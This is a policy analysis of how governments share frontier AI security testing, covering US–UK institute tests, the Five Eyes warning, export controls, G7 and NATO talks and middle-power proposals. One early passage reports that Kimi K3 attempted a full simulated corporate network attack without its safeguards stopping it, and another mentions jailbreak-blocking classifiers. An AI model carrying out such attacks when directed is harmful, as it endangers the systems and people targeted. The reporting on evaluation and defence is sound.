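In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute CAISI, which Carvao (2025) described as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, continued to work with the same companies, though often separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how each institute tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Each institute had its own agreement with Anthropic, so the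 company received both sets of findings, but neither institute was guaranteed to see the other's.

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists no evaluation by the two institutes alone between that of o1 in December 2024 and July 2026, a gap of nineteen months. They may well have exchanged results in private. Their next published test was of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, so defenders had a few days' notice of the model's capabilities before the planned download date.

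One of the two main tests in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

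The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

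The institutes produced that result in a week, and a hospital's security team could use it. But cooperation was easy because Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. No American company had to consent to the testing, and Washington had no reason to hide the model's weaknesses. The institutes' joint tests in 2024, by contrast, covered unreleased American models. The Kimi K3 test is good evidence that the two staffs can still work together quickly, but much weaker evidence that Washington would share findings about an unreleased American model.

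The institutes do not always divide the work. Each also assessed GLM-5.2 separately, which was a useful cross-check if they compared their results and duplication if they did not.

The American centre's current mandate gives it little reason to share. NIST tells it to coordinate with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the US government, and names no foreign counterpart. It also asks the centre to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, an awkward aim for a partner in developing common standards. But in October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still listed the centre among the technical authorities with which the British institute had tested and researched frontier models. The partnership has survived a change of president and two changes to the American centre's name. This seems to be due more to the people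 who do the testing than to their instructions.

### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies from the five countries, including Britain's NCSC and America's NSA and CISA, jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They addressed company boards as much as technicians, and advised them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They conceded that none of this advice was new, but AI had made it urgent because attackers now needed less time to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack.

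The statement contains no model names, test scores or software flaws. The agencies had agreed on advice to the public, which is different from exchanging evidence. That agreement has some value, since a company with offices in Toronto and Sydney now gets the same instructions in both. The agencies may have exchanged much in private before settling on "months" as their forecast, and they called the way they share threat information "critical to our collective security". But readers cannot tell which tests, if any, led to that forecast, so they cannot judge how far to trust it. The statement is public, so a Polish or Japanese hospital gains as much from it as a British one.

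The Five Eyes countries issued their joint statement on frontier AI on 22 June, ten days after the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. The ban still applied to citizens of the four members other than the United States.

### Britain's agreement with Australia

Britain has also been making its own agreements. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and an Australian counterpart, Andrew Charlton, were due to sign a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The memorandum links AISI with the new Australian AI Safety Institute, and the announcement says it will "open the door" to staff exchanges.

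The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the terms as aims. Each side hopes to share information and expertise on what new AI systems can do, their risks and the best ways to test them. The overview also lists joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which national institutes work on common methods. Neither government's summary mentions access to models, unpatched vulnerabilities or classified results.

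Australia could not have done much with raw test data in May, because it was still setting up its institute. The most sensitive access, to Mythos, went to an intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, through an arrangement with the American company Anthropic. The memorandum offered the new civilian institute help in learning how to test. For a country starting from nothing, that help may be worth more than a set of scores, because a government that knows how to test can examine any model it can get, including the Chinese models it can test without anyone's permission.

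AISI has also announced partnerships with Canada's institute and with Inria, a French national research institute, and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June 2026. These look like separate ties between Britain and each country, and they extend beyond the Five Eyes to France and Germany, both members of the European Union.

### Three circles

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest design for a small group. It was published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and one of its four authors is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The paper calls the US–UK memorandum "a wise move" and proposes building three circles of cooperation around it.

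The innermost circle would be a defensive coalition that works out what hostile states or criminals could do with the most advanced AI, and how to counter it. Its staff would push models towards dangerous behaviour, and might train models specifically to do harm, to learn what warning signs to look for. A laboratory that builds dangerous models is itself a hazard, and each additional laboratory needs very strong security. This is a better reason to keep the group small than the secrecy of test scores.

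The coalition would also be separate from regulators. It could give them relevant information but would not regulate companies itself, partly so that companies could trust it with their secrets. The European Commission's AI Office would therefore be a poor fit for the core because it is a regulator, regardless of what Washington thought of Europe. That objection would not apply to ENISA, which advises on security, or to a European testing institute without enforcement powers.

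Zelikow and colleagues preferred to start with the two institutes and expand from there, rather than make the Five Eyes the core by "automatic reflex". They noted that the alliance grew out of wartime cooperation on intercepting signals, while AI defence depends on where the companies, scientists and suppliers are. They thought the Five Eyes could still offer experience in building trust across borders and guarding against spies.

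A second circle would add the countries that dominate the supply of AI hardware. Outside China, the paper lists these as the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Of these six, only the United States belongs to the Five Eyes. The paper discusses, without endorsing, a version in which the leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with states that agree to regulate AI at home, and could enforce the agreement with export controls on hardware. The outermost circle would share scientific understanding with almost every country, including China, through bodies such as the thirty-country panel behind the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

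The outer circles would mostly get conclusions, in the form of guidance, protocols and eventually standards. That division was reasonable in December 2024, but it fits less well now that models find large numbers of flaws in widely used software. An engineer in Seoul or Munich can't repair a particular flaw from general guidance and needs the details. Unless a small circle that finds such flaws regularly shares the details with people outside it, its own members will be left running the same unrepaired software.

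The paper also assumed that civilian institutes would continue to lead on both sides of the Atlantic. The June 2026 executive order put the NSA in charge instead. This may help the Five Eyes, since the NSA already works with its four partner agencies every day.

### Who is left out, and who decides

A circle of two or five countries leaves out the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, an EU member, make essential hardware. *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, points out that allies like Japan control key inputs to AI, can open or close their own markets to it and help shape international standards. Such countries can damage American interests if Washington excludes them. Giambertoni's RAND study *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*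 (2026) calls European wariness of depending on the United States "neither irrational nor hostile" and describes it as a legitimate response to an accumulated imbalance. Restricting test results to English-speaking allies would add to that imbalance. Leaving out Ukraine would deprive the circle of first-hand evidence of attacks.

The other weakness is within the group, because four of the five governments depend on the United States, where the leading developers are based. Both the June directive and the September request about AISI affected Britain. Secrecy rules can also limit sharing, since American officials may not pass material marked for Americans only even to a British official with the highest British clearance.

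*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the directive as part of a growing pattern of controlling who gets a model, with security as the stated reason. In a paper announced by the University of Surrey, Rogoyski and Woodward write that legal commentators considered the directive the first use of export controls against a live AI service. Rogoyski and Woodward doubt that open models are a sufficient fallback. Washington has reportedly considered limiting American use of Chinese open models, and if it asked its allies to do the same, Britain could lose that fallback as well.

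Britain can offer skilled testers in return. In 2024 Zelikow and colleagues thought it might be ahead of the United States in running sensitive security tests and learning how to do them. An American agency that shuts AISI out loses a second team that might catch what it missed. That gives Washington a reason to cooperate, but evidently not one strong enough to prevent the September request.

The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation, even though Americans and Britons had built the atomic bomb together. Britain then built its own bomb, and the two governments restored the partnership only in the late 1950s. A British minister who wanted Britain to have its own frontier model today would need far more money and computing power than the government has ever given AISI.

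### Can a small circle grow?

Defenders of the small circle reply that it is only a start. They argue that two institutes can work out how to run a test together, protect the tasks and publish the result, and then teach others a procedure that works. Thirty governments writing those rules from scratch might not agree on them before the next model appears.

Some evidence supports this. The 2024 memorandum promised similar partnerships with other countries, and Britain has since made several. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises that AISI helped to develop for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals who were exploiting a fictional government-backed AI model.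 None of those countries is in the Five Eyes, and the exercises did not require anyone to share secrets.

So far, however, the wider sharing has mostly covered methods and advice. There is no public sign that AISI's newer partners receive unreleased models or details of unpatched flaws through it, and under originator control Britain could not pass on American secrets without American consent. The Five Eyes has had the same five members since the 1950s. Zelikow and colleagues recount that, in the nuclear case, the Eisenhower administration moved towards sharing more with allies and the Kennedy administration then retreated.

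Anthropic, by comparison, took eight weeks to widen Project Glasswing. It could move that fast because it owned the model and had set its own security requirements for newcomers. The United States and Britain have published no equivalent requirements for governments. Until they do, a country such as Japan or Poland cannot know what it would have to do to join, or whether anyone intends to admit it.

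## A coalition of democracies led by Washington

Under this plan, the United States would share restricted AI models, and what it knows about them, with other democracies, and would lead the group that set the terms. Washington would admit all its close allies together, so Japan and Poland would not have to wait for an invitation. Supporters accept American leadership because American companies own the models. They think Washington could agree to the plan because it needs things the allies own, especially the machines that make advanced chips.

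Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued at the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Evian, France, in June 2026 that it was in the mutual interest of the United States and Europe that Europeans could safely use the best models. She said the two had "complementary strengths" and interconnected financial systems (The National, 2026). The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part.

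### The Evian summit

The summit opened on 15 June, three days after the American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Around the opening dinner, several delegations raised the subject with American officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had sent the order. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites diplomats who described a plan to give selected "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models. President Trump's executive order had used the same phrase two weeks earlier.

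The White House would say only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies". Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had decided not to give the allies access. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources or second-hand reporting, and Lutnick could have listened to the idea without meaning to adopt it.

On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Trump and Lutnick both attended. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, relying on CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted members to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, on a trade in chips that excluded China,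 and on the dangers of AI in cyber operations and bioterrorism.

Two of CNBC's sources said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Carney's office did not immediately comment. Even if the sources are right, his agreement would not commit Canada to joining a coalition on American terms.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a looser arrangement, an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Such a forum could spread knowledge about the models without giving any government access to them.

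The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, none of them devoted to frontier AI. The *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) covers the subject in one paragraph. It asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks further, asks the G7's cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing" where appropriate, and encourages cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other more. The paragraph does not mention access to models or trusted partners. The cyber expert group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, so its information would help banks before it helped hospitals or power grids.

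The G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors refers to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for measuring how AI affects children. It does not commit anyone to share the results of cyber tests. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, describes the phrase more broadly, as a unanimous agreement on assessing AI models.

President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, also went further than the text. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026), he announced that a number of democracies would build a platform to set common standards and share what they learned about AI's effects on cybersecurity. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon", he said, adding that ministers would finalise it in September. But the leaders had signed no joint declaration on the subject, as Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground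 on AI access and safeguards* reported, so a government that changed its mind would not be breaking a written promise.

### What became of the trusted partners

The diplomats at Evian had wanted a way round the export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, which removed the most urgent reason for a deal, but the allies still had no assurance about the next model.

By September, the White House was using the name "trusted partner" for something different, a list of companies allowed to use the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread confusion about the programme. There is no public sign that an allied government has joined it, or that the talks with Lutnick produced an agreement. The White House's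 request to keep new models from British testers also became public in September.

In mid-September Carney said that a global "technology stability" organisation would make sense, similar to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts. It would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Such a board could give its members a common set of results, but only if American developers handed over unreleased models and Washington did not object.

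The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI at an online meeting on 20 October, and the United States took part. France, as chair, then issued a statement calling for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The statement pointed to existing bodies and voluntary cooperation with developers for the practical work. One scheme it named is the Hiroshima AI Process, through which developers voluntarily publish reports on their safety practices. Thirty-one organisations had filed reports under the latest version by October, up from 19 in the first round.

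The statement also raised the option of a high-level group on frontier AI. The G7 currently deals with the subject separately through digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. A group that linked them could help in an emergency, when the agency that learns of an attack may not be the one that talks to the banks. But the ministers did not decide to create it, and four months after Evian the allies had no agreed way to get access to a restricted model.

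### What each side would give

Amodei set out the exchange more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month as the summit. He proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would align their safety rules, and their regulators would learn from each other how to measure dangerous abilities. Members would also defend each other with AI and share intelligence that AI helped to collect. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Amodei wants membership to be attractive enough that most countries eventually meet them.

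Keeping chips from China depends on the allies that make essential chip hardware. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that works on relations with Europe, counts Germany among them in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The best-known supplier is the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. If the Netherlands sold those machines to China, an American ban on finished chips would achieve much less. The think tank argues that existing international export control groups cannot do this job because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly for AI.

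An ally that restricts its sales gives up substantial revenue. In the RAND study of transatlantic AI cooperation, Giambertoni considers the limits on ASML's sales to China necessary but warns that the lost revenue puts pressure on research that the American chip industry also relies on. Europe is also a large market for American AI, and its governments can steer public contracts to local suppliers if they stop trusting American ones.

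In return, the allies would want the models and the knowledge that comes with them. The essay's list of goals for the coalition covers chips, methods of measurement and intelligence, but includes no promise of early access to restricted models or details of unpatched flaws. Amodei reportedly added "structured access" at the Evian lunch, without any public explanation of who would get which version, or when. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. The limits may still be a good idea, but a Dutch minister asked to impose them has good reason to want the American commitments in writing.

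The G7 is also an awkward place to negotiate the bargain, because South Korea and Taiwan are not members and the Netherlands has no seat of its own. Washington has been pursuing the allies' side of the bargain elsewhere, through Pax Silica, an American initiative to stop China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. By April 2026 Sweden and Greece had joined but the EU as a whole had not, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026). The Dutch hesitated to join an American-led group that bypassed Brussels.

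### A working group, and why earlier bodies achieved little

To settle such questions, the German Marshall Fund paper proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where governments and regulators could resolve export control disputes before they do more damage. The group would build on a commitment the US and EU made in their 2025 Turnberry trade deal to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. Under such an agreement, each side would accept some of the other's checks, so companies would not have to repeat them.

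That is a modest foundation, because the commitment is only to pursue an agreement, and recognising a security check on a product is much easier than handing over a restricted model or a secret flaw. The proposal also sets no notice period or duty to consult, so a working group could have helped on 12 June only if Washington had chosen to tell it about the order beforehand.

Giambertoni finds that the existing bodies for cooperation between Europe and the United States are underused but handle dialogue, joint research and market access reasonably well. They have not produced a strategic partnership, which Giambertoni defines as a lasting, formal collaboration that gives each side something it could not efficiently get alone and some protection from short-term politics. Such a partnership is supposed to soften shocks like the June shutdown.

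In *Allies and partners*, written for the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) attribute much of the trouble to distrust. The administration has concentrated on exporting American AI, while allies fear that Washington could force a diplomatic concession by using a "kill switch" on systems they depend on. The paper appeared eleven days before the June shutdown, though there is no evidence that American officials were seeking a concession then.

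In a paper published in April, Calcara and Meyers blame both the United States and Europe. American policy changes too often for Europeans to plan around it, and both the Biden and Trump administrations consulted allies too little. EU governments, meanwhile, have not agreed on how far to treat China as a threat. They conclude that a grand agreement on AI is out of reach for now, and recommend regular talks, joint planning for crises and cooperation on older types of chip, where interests are closer.

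Governments have more room to agree on testing. Scott and Pan recommend that countries that regularly evaluate advanced models, such as the United States and Britain, share their results with others, eventually in real time. They do not separate headline scores from more sensitive findings. Giambertoni compares four possible futures for AI, which differ in how open the best models are and in whether general or specialised systems earn most of the money. Only two kinds of cooperation are worthwhile in all four: making evaluations and standards compatible, and protecting the supply of lithography machines. Governments could therefore start on common test methods before settling who gets Mythos.

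### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO, the transatlantic military alliance, seems better placed than a new coalition. Its members already exchange secrets and plan for cyberattacks together. They met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, only a week after the United States lifted the export controls.

Before the summit, however, an official told Politico that AI and cyber would get only brief mentions in the closing statement. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of cyber policy at NATO, explains in The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* that allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus and talk about them on the sidelines instead. The US State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, was not sending anyone. Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate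 them" over access to models.

These were expectations, and officials may have made progress in private. Anthropic had reportedly admitted NATO itself, among others, to Project Glasswing in June. But secure channels and long habits of cooperation were evidently not enough to put access on the formal agenda. A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but allies could not be sure that Washington would let them keep those they already had.

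### Objections to American leadership

A coalition would give Washington another way to use the bargaining power that comes with controlling access. It could, for example, ask new members to buy American chips in exchange for admission. Calcara and Meyers describe an administration that already uses export controls partly as leverage. In 2025 it tightened controls on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed course, reportedly in return for 15% of the sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee. To avoid higher tariffs and export controls, European governments have promised, among other things, to buy large volumes of American AI chips.

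Supporters can fairly reply that the allies have leverage too, and that a written agreement would protect them better than the current ad hoc arrangements. But allied pressure would take much longer to work than American pressure. Lutnick's letter took two models offline the day it arrived. If the Netherlands held back lithography machines, American chipmakers might not feel the loss until they tried to expand their factories, while ASML would lose sales immediately. Unless the agreement set fixed terms for suspending access, its weaker members would still depend on goodwill.

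Washington would also have to decide which allies count as close. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which controlled exports of AI chips, sorted countries into tiers and put Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states under stricter licensing than other EU members, although all six strongly supported American security policy. European officials worried that the rule would split the EU's single market. The Trump administration withdrew it, but a list of trusted partners could divide the EU in the same way.

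Disagreement over China is a problem for the export control half of the bargain. Governments that differ on whether to sell chip equipment to China can still tell each other which power-station software has a dangerous flaw. Calcara and Meyers also note that the EU and the United States cooperated closely on sanctions and export controls after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so agreement is possible when both see the same threat. Differences over regulation may also be narrowing. Scott and Pan point to European proposals to delay parts of the AI Act. A coalition that began by sharing software flaws and test methods could leave the harder arguments about trade until later, though Washington would then be giving away some of what it hoped to exchange for export controls.

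In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects to the coalition's closed membership. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances, and poor countries with weak cyber defences are among the most exposed. Ryan argues that a closed group lacks legitimacy with those it leaves out and cannot check what happens in countries that do not belong. Ryan considers the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a better model because its inspectors deal with rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI, and a body with broad membership to have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

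This argument is strong when applied to rules for building dangerous AI, since China will not follow rules written by a group that exists partly to deny it chips. It is weaker when applied to sharing secrets, because members of a body that included Russia would be reckless to give that body a list of unpatched flaws in their power grids. Ryan concedes that verification is difficult in both biology and cyber, and recalls that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work.

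A coalition could keep unpatched flaws to itself and still help outsiders, by getting the software's maintainers to fix them quickly and by publishing its test methods. It could also invite outsiders to discuss what they need. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the ministers' meeting in October, but only for the session on young people's safety online.

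## Cooperation led by Europe, the middle powers and Britain's G20 plan

Any coalition led by Washington would leave its members exposed to another letter like the one that shut down Fable 5. Several research institutes therefore want the "middle powers" to pool what they know among themselves. The term covers countries with economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and the larger members of the European Union. None of them controls a frontier developer. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.)

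A country whose hospitals, factories and armed forces run on foreign models can keep its formal sovereignty and still lose practical control over them. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites the June shutdown as evidence that this risk is real. Brookings wants middle powers to have enough capacity and choice that no single government can halt their essential work, but it does not recommend breaking with American suppliers.

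### Alignment or coordination

Chatham House wrote on 3 June 2026, nine days before the shutdown, that a middle power could align itself with the United States or China, offering an AI company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for its best models. This has some merit, because the next leap in hacking ability is unlikely to come from any other country. But hosting data centres does little for a country's cyber defence, and alignment does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis. Britain, for example, had helped to test Fable 5 but lost access in the shutdown along with everyone else.

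The alternative is coordination. Chatham House divides it into institutions, interests and diplomacy, all of which depend on shared information. Governments would strengthen the International Network, the group of national AI testing bodies, so that members could exchange warnings and support rapid response teams across borders. They would also form groups with companies to share information about risks, as the cybersecurity industry already does, and negotiate with AI developers as a bloc. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host back channels, private lines of communication that stay open when official talks stall.

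The bloc would have bargaining power because developers want customers who trust them and no disruption to the systems everyone uses. Two decisions suggest that this works. Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, and OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its restricted cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. But Washington was not objecting when the companies made these decisions.

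A bloc is also hard to hold together, because each member may do better with a private deal. In October Britain seems to have regained its testers' access by lobbying the White House on its own. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should make it in the interests of Washington and the developers to continue that access, while preparing to lose it. A government following the first half of that advice would hesitate to lead a group that annoyed Washington.

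A middle-power group might well annoy Washington. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but it did not name China, and its wording could also cover a middle-power group. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

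### A network for measuring AI

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments stated their intention to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Ten members launched it in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the network called its members "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). At the launch, NIST announced the findings of a first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on assessing risks, and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

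The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that the new name reflected a greater emphasis on developing testing methods. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

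These arrangements work well for comparing methods but poorly in an emergency, because attackers will not wait for the next conference and a technical institute cannot commit its government to a response. Chatham House concedes that the Network was "not designed for political action". Companies and civil society groups attend its events, which helps debate about methods but rules out discussing unpatched flaws. No existing system of security clearances covers all ten members.

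The United States is also a member, so governments that wanted to plan for losing American access would have to meet elsewhere. Germany and the Netherlands take part only through the EU. Germany's National Security Council approved a national AI security institute in June 2026, which could give the country its own testing body to bring to such a group.

### What the EU can demand

The EU has tried both negotiation and law. Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Despite the size of the EU's market, the agency did not get Mythos 5 until September, about three months later, when the model was no longer the latest.

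The Commission also issued an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July, but such plans do not bind developers. The binding requirements come from the AI Act, whose strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. Developers must test such models, including with simulated attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

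The office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not show whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts may use the model through a software interface or get access to its source code. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

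No other middle power has comparable rights over American developers. But the Act covers only models placed on the EU market, so a developer that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1, could argue that the Act does not yet apply. Companies might also delay European releases if the AI Office pressed too hard. The Act's confidentiality rules also limit what the office could share with Japan or Canada.

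### Rehearsing a crisis

The exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, developed for Germany, the Netherlands and France give some idea of what governments would need from each other. In the first of each exercise's two rounds, the officials playing ministers had some leverage over the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional state-funded model that criminals were using. In the second, the officials lost that leverage when a rival open model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared.

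Shamir and colleagues report that participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Participants also discussed whether to keep threat intelligence within small trusted groups or share it broadly, even with potential adversaries.

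Only 45 to 60 officials took part across the three countries, and a game cannot show that a middle-power network would stop a real attack. It is more useful as evidence of what governments lack when an attack begins. Governments could fill many of these gaps without a frontier model by agreeing on emergency thresholds and surveying their weakest systems beforehand.

The exercises also suggest that a home-grown developer would not solve the problem. The state had paid for FlowGPT but still had no reliable way to assess the model and depended on what the developer chose to disclose. Participants proposed using public funding and government contracts to obtain more information.

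### Shared evidence or a shared model

The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that promotes international cooperation, wants to build independent knowledge of what AI can do for attackers. Its paper *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) draws on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries. It finds that research teams can rarely compare or build on each other's results because they use different tests, model versions and amounts of computing power.

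Computing power is a particular problem because a model's measured abilities keep rising as testers use more of it. An institute with a small budget may therefore report that a model is safer than it is. The white paper also cites government tests in which the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, so a reassuring result soon goes out of date. Both problems are good reasons to pool budgets.

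The forum's remedy is a joint research roadmap to steer public and charitable money towards the questions governments most need answered. The first results are due in November 2026. A parallel project covers how to report misuse that has already happened. The roadmap would help most with public methods and long-term research. It would not give anyone access to a restricted model, because independent researchers still depend on access that developers, in the forum's words, "grant and can withdraw".

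A more ambitious plan would remove that dependence by building a frontier model jointly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from 29 researchers, including several at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four options for middle powers. They can import closed models, which suppliers may cut off, or adopt open ones, which lag behind. They can each back a national champion, which is expensive and duplicates infrastructure. The memo recommends the fourth option, a partnership like CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the aircraft maker Airbus. Members would pool chips, data and staff. They would have plenty of talent to draw on, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

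With such a model, members could test every version without asking a foreign company or government. But the memo estimated that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. It projected that the leading computing cluster would cost about $20.6 billion by 2028. It also assumed that Europe would have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but Brookings reports that the Commission opened the tender for them only on 30 July 2026.

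Even a completed partnership might still be subject to American export controls. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A joint model might end its members' dependence on American developers in the long run, but it cannot help them in the next year or two.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking an agreement that would extend well beyond the democracies. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 is a forum of large economies that includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States and the European Union.

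*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about known risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

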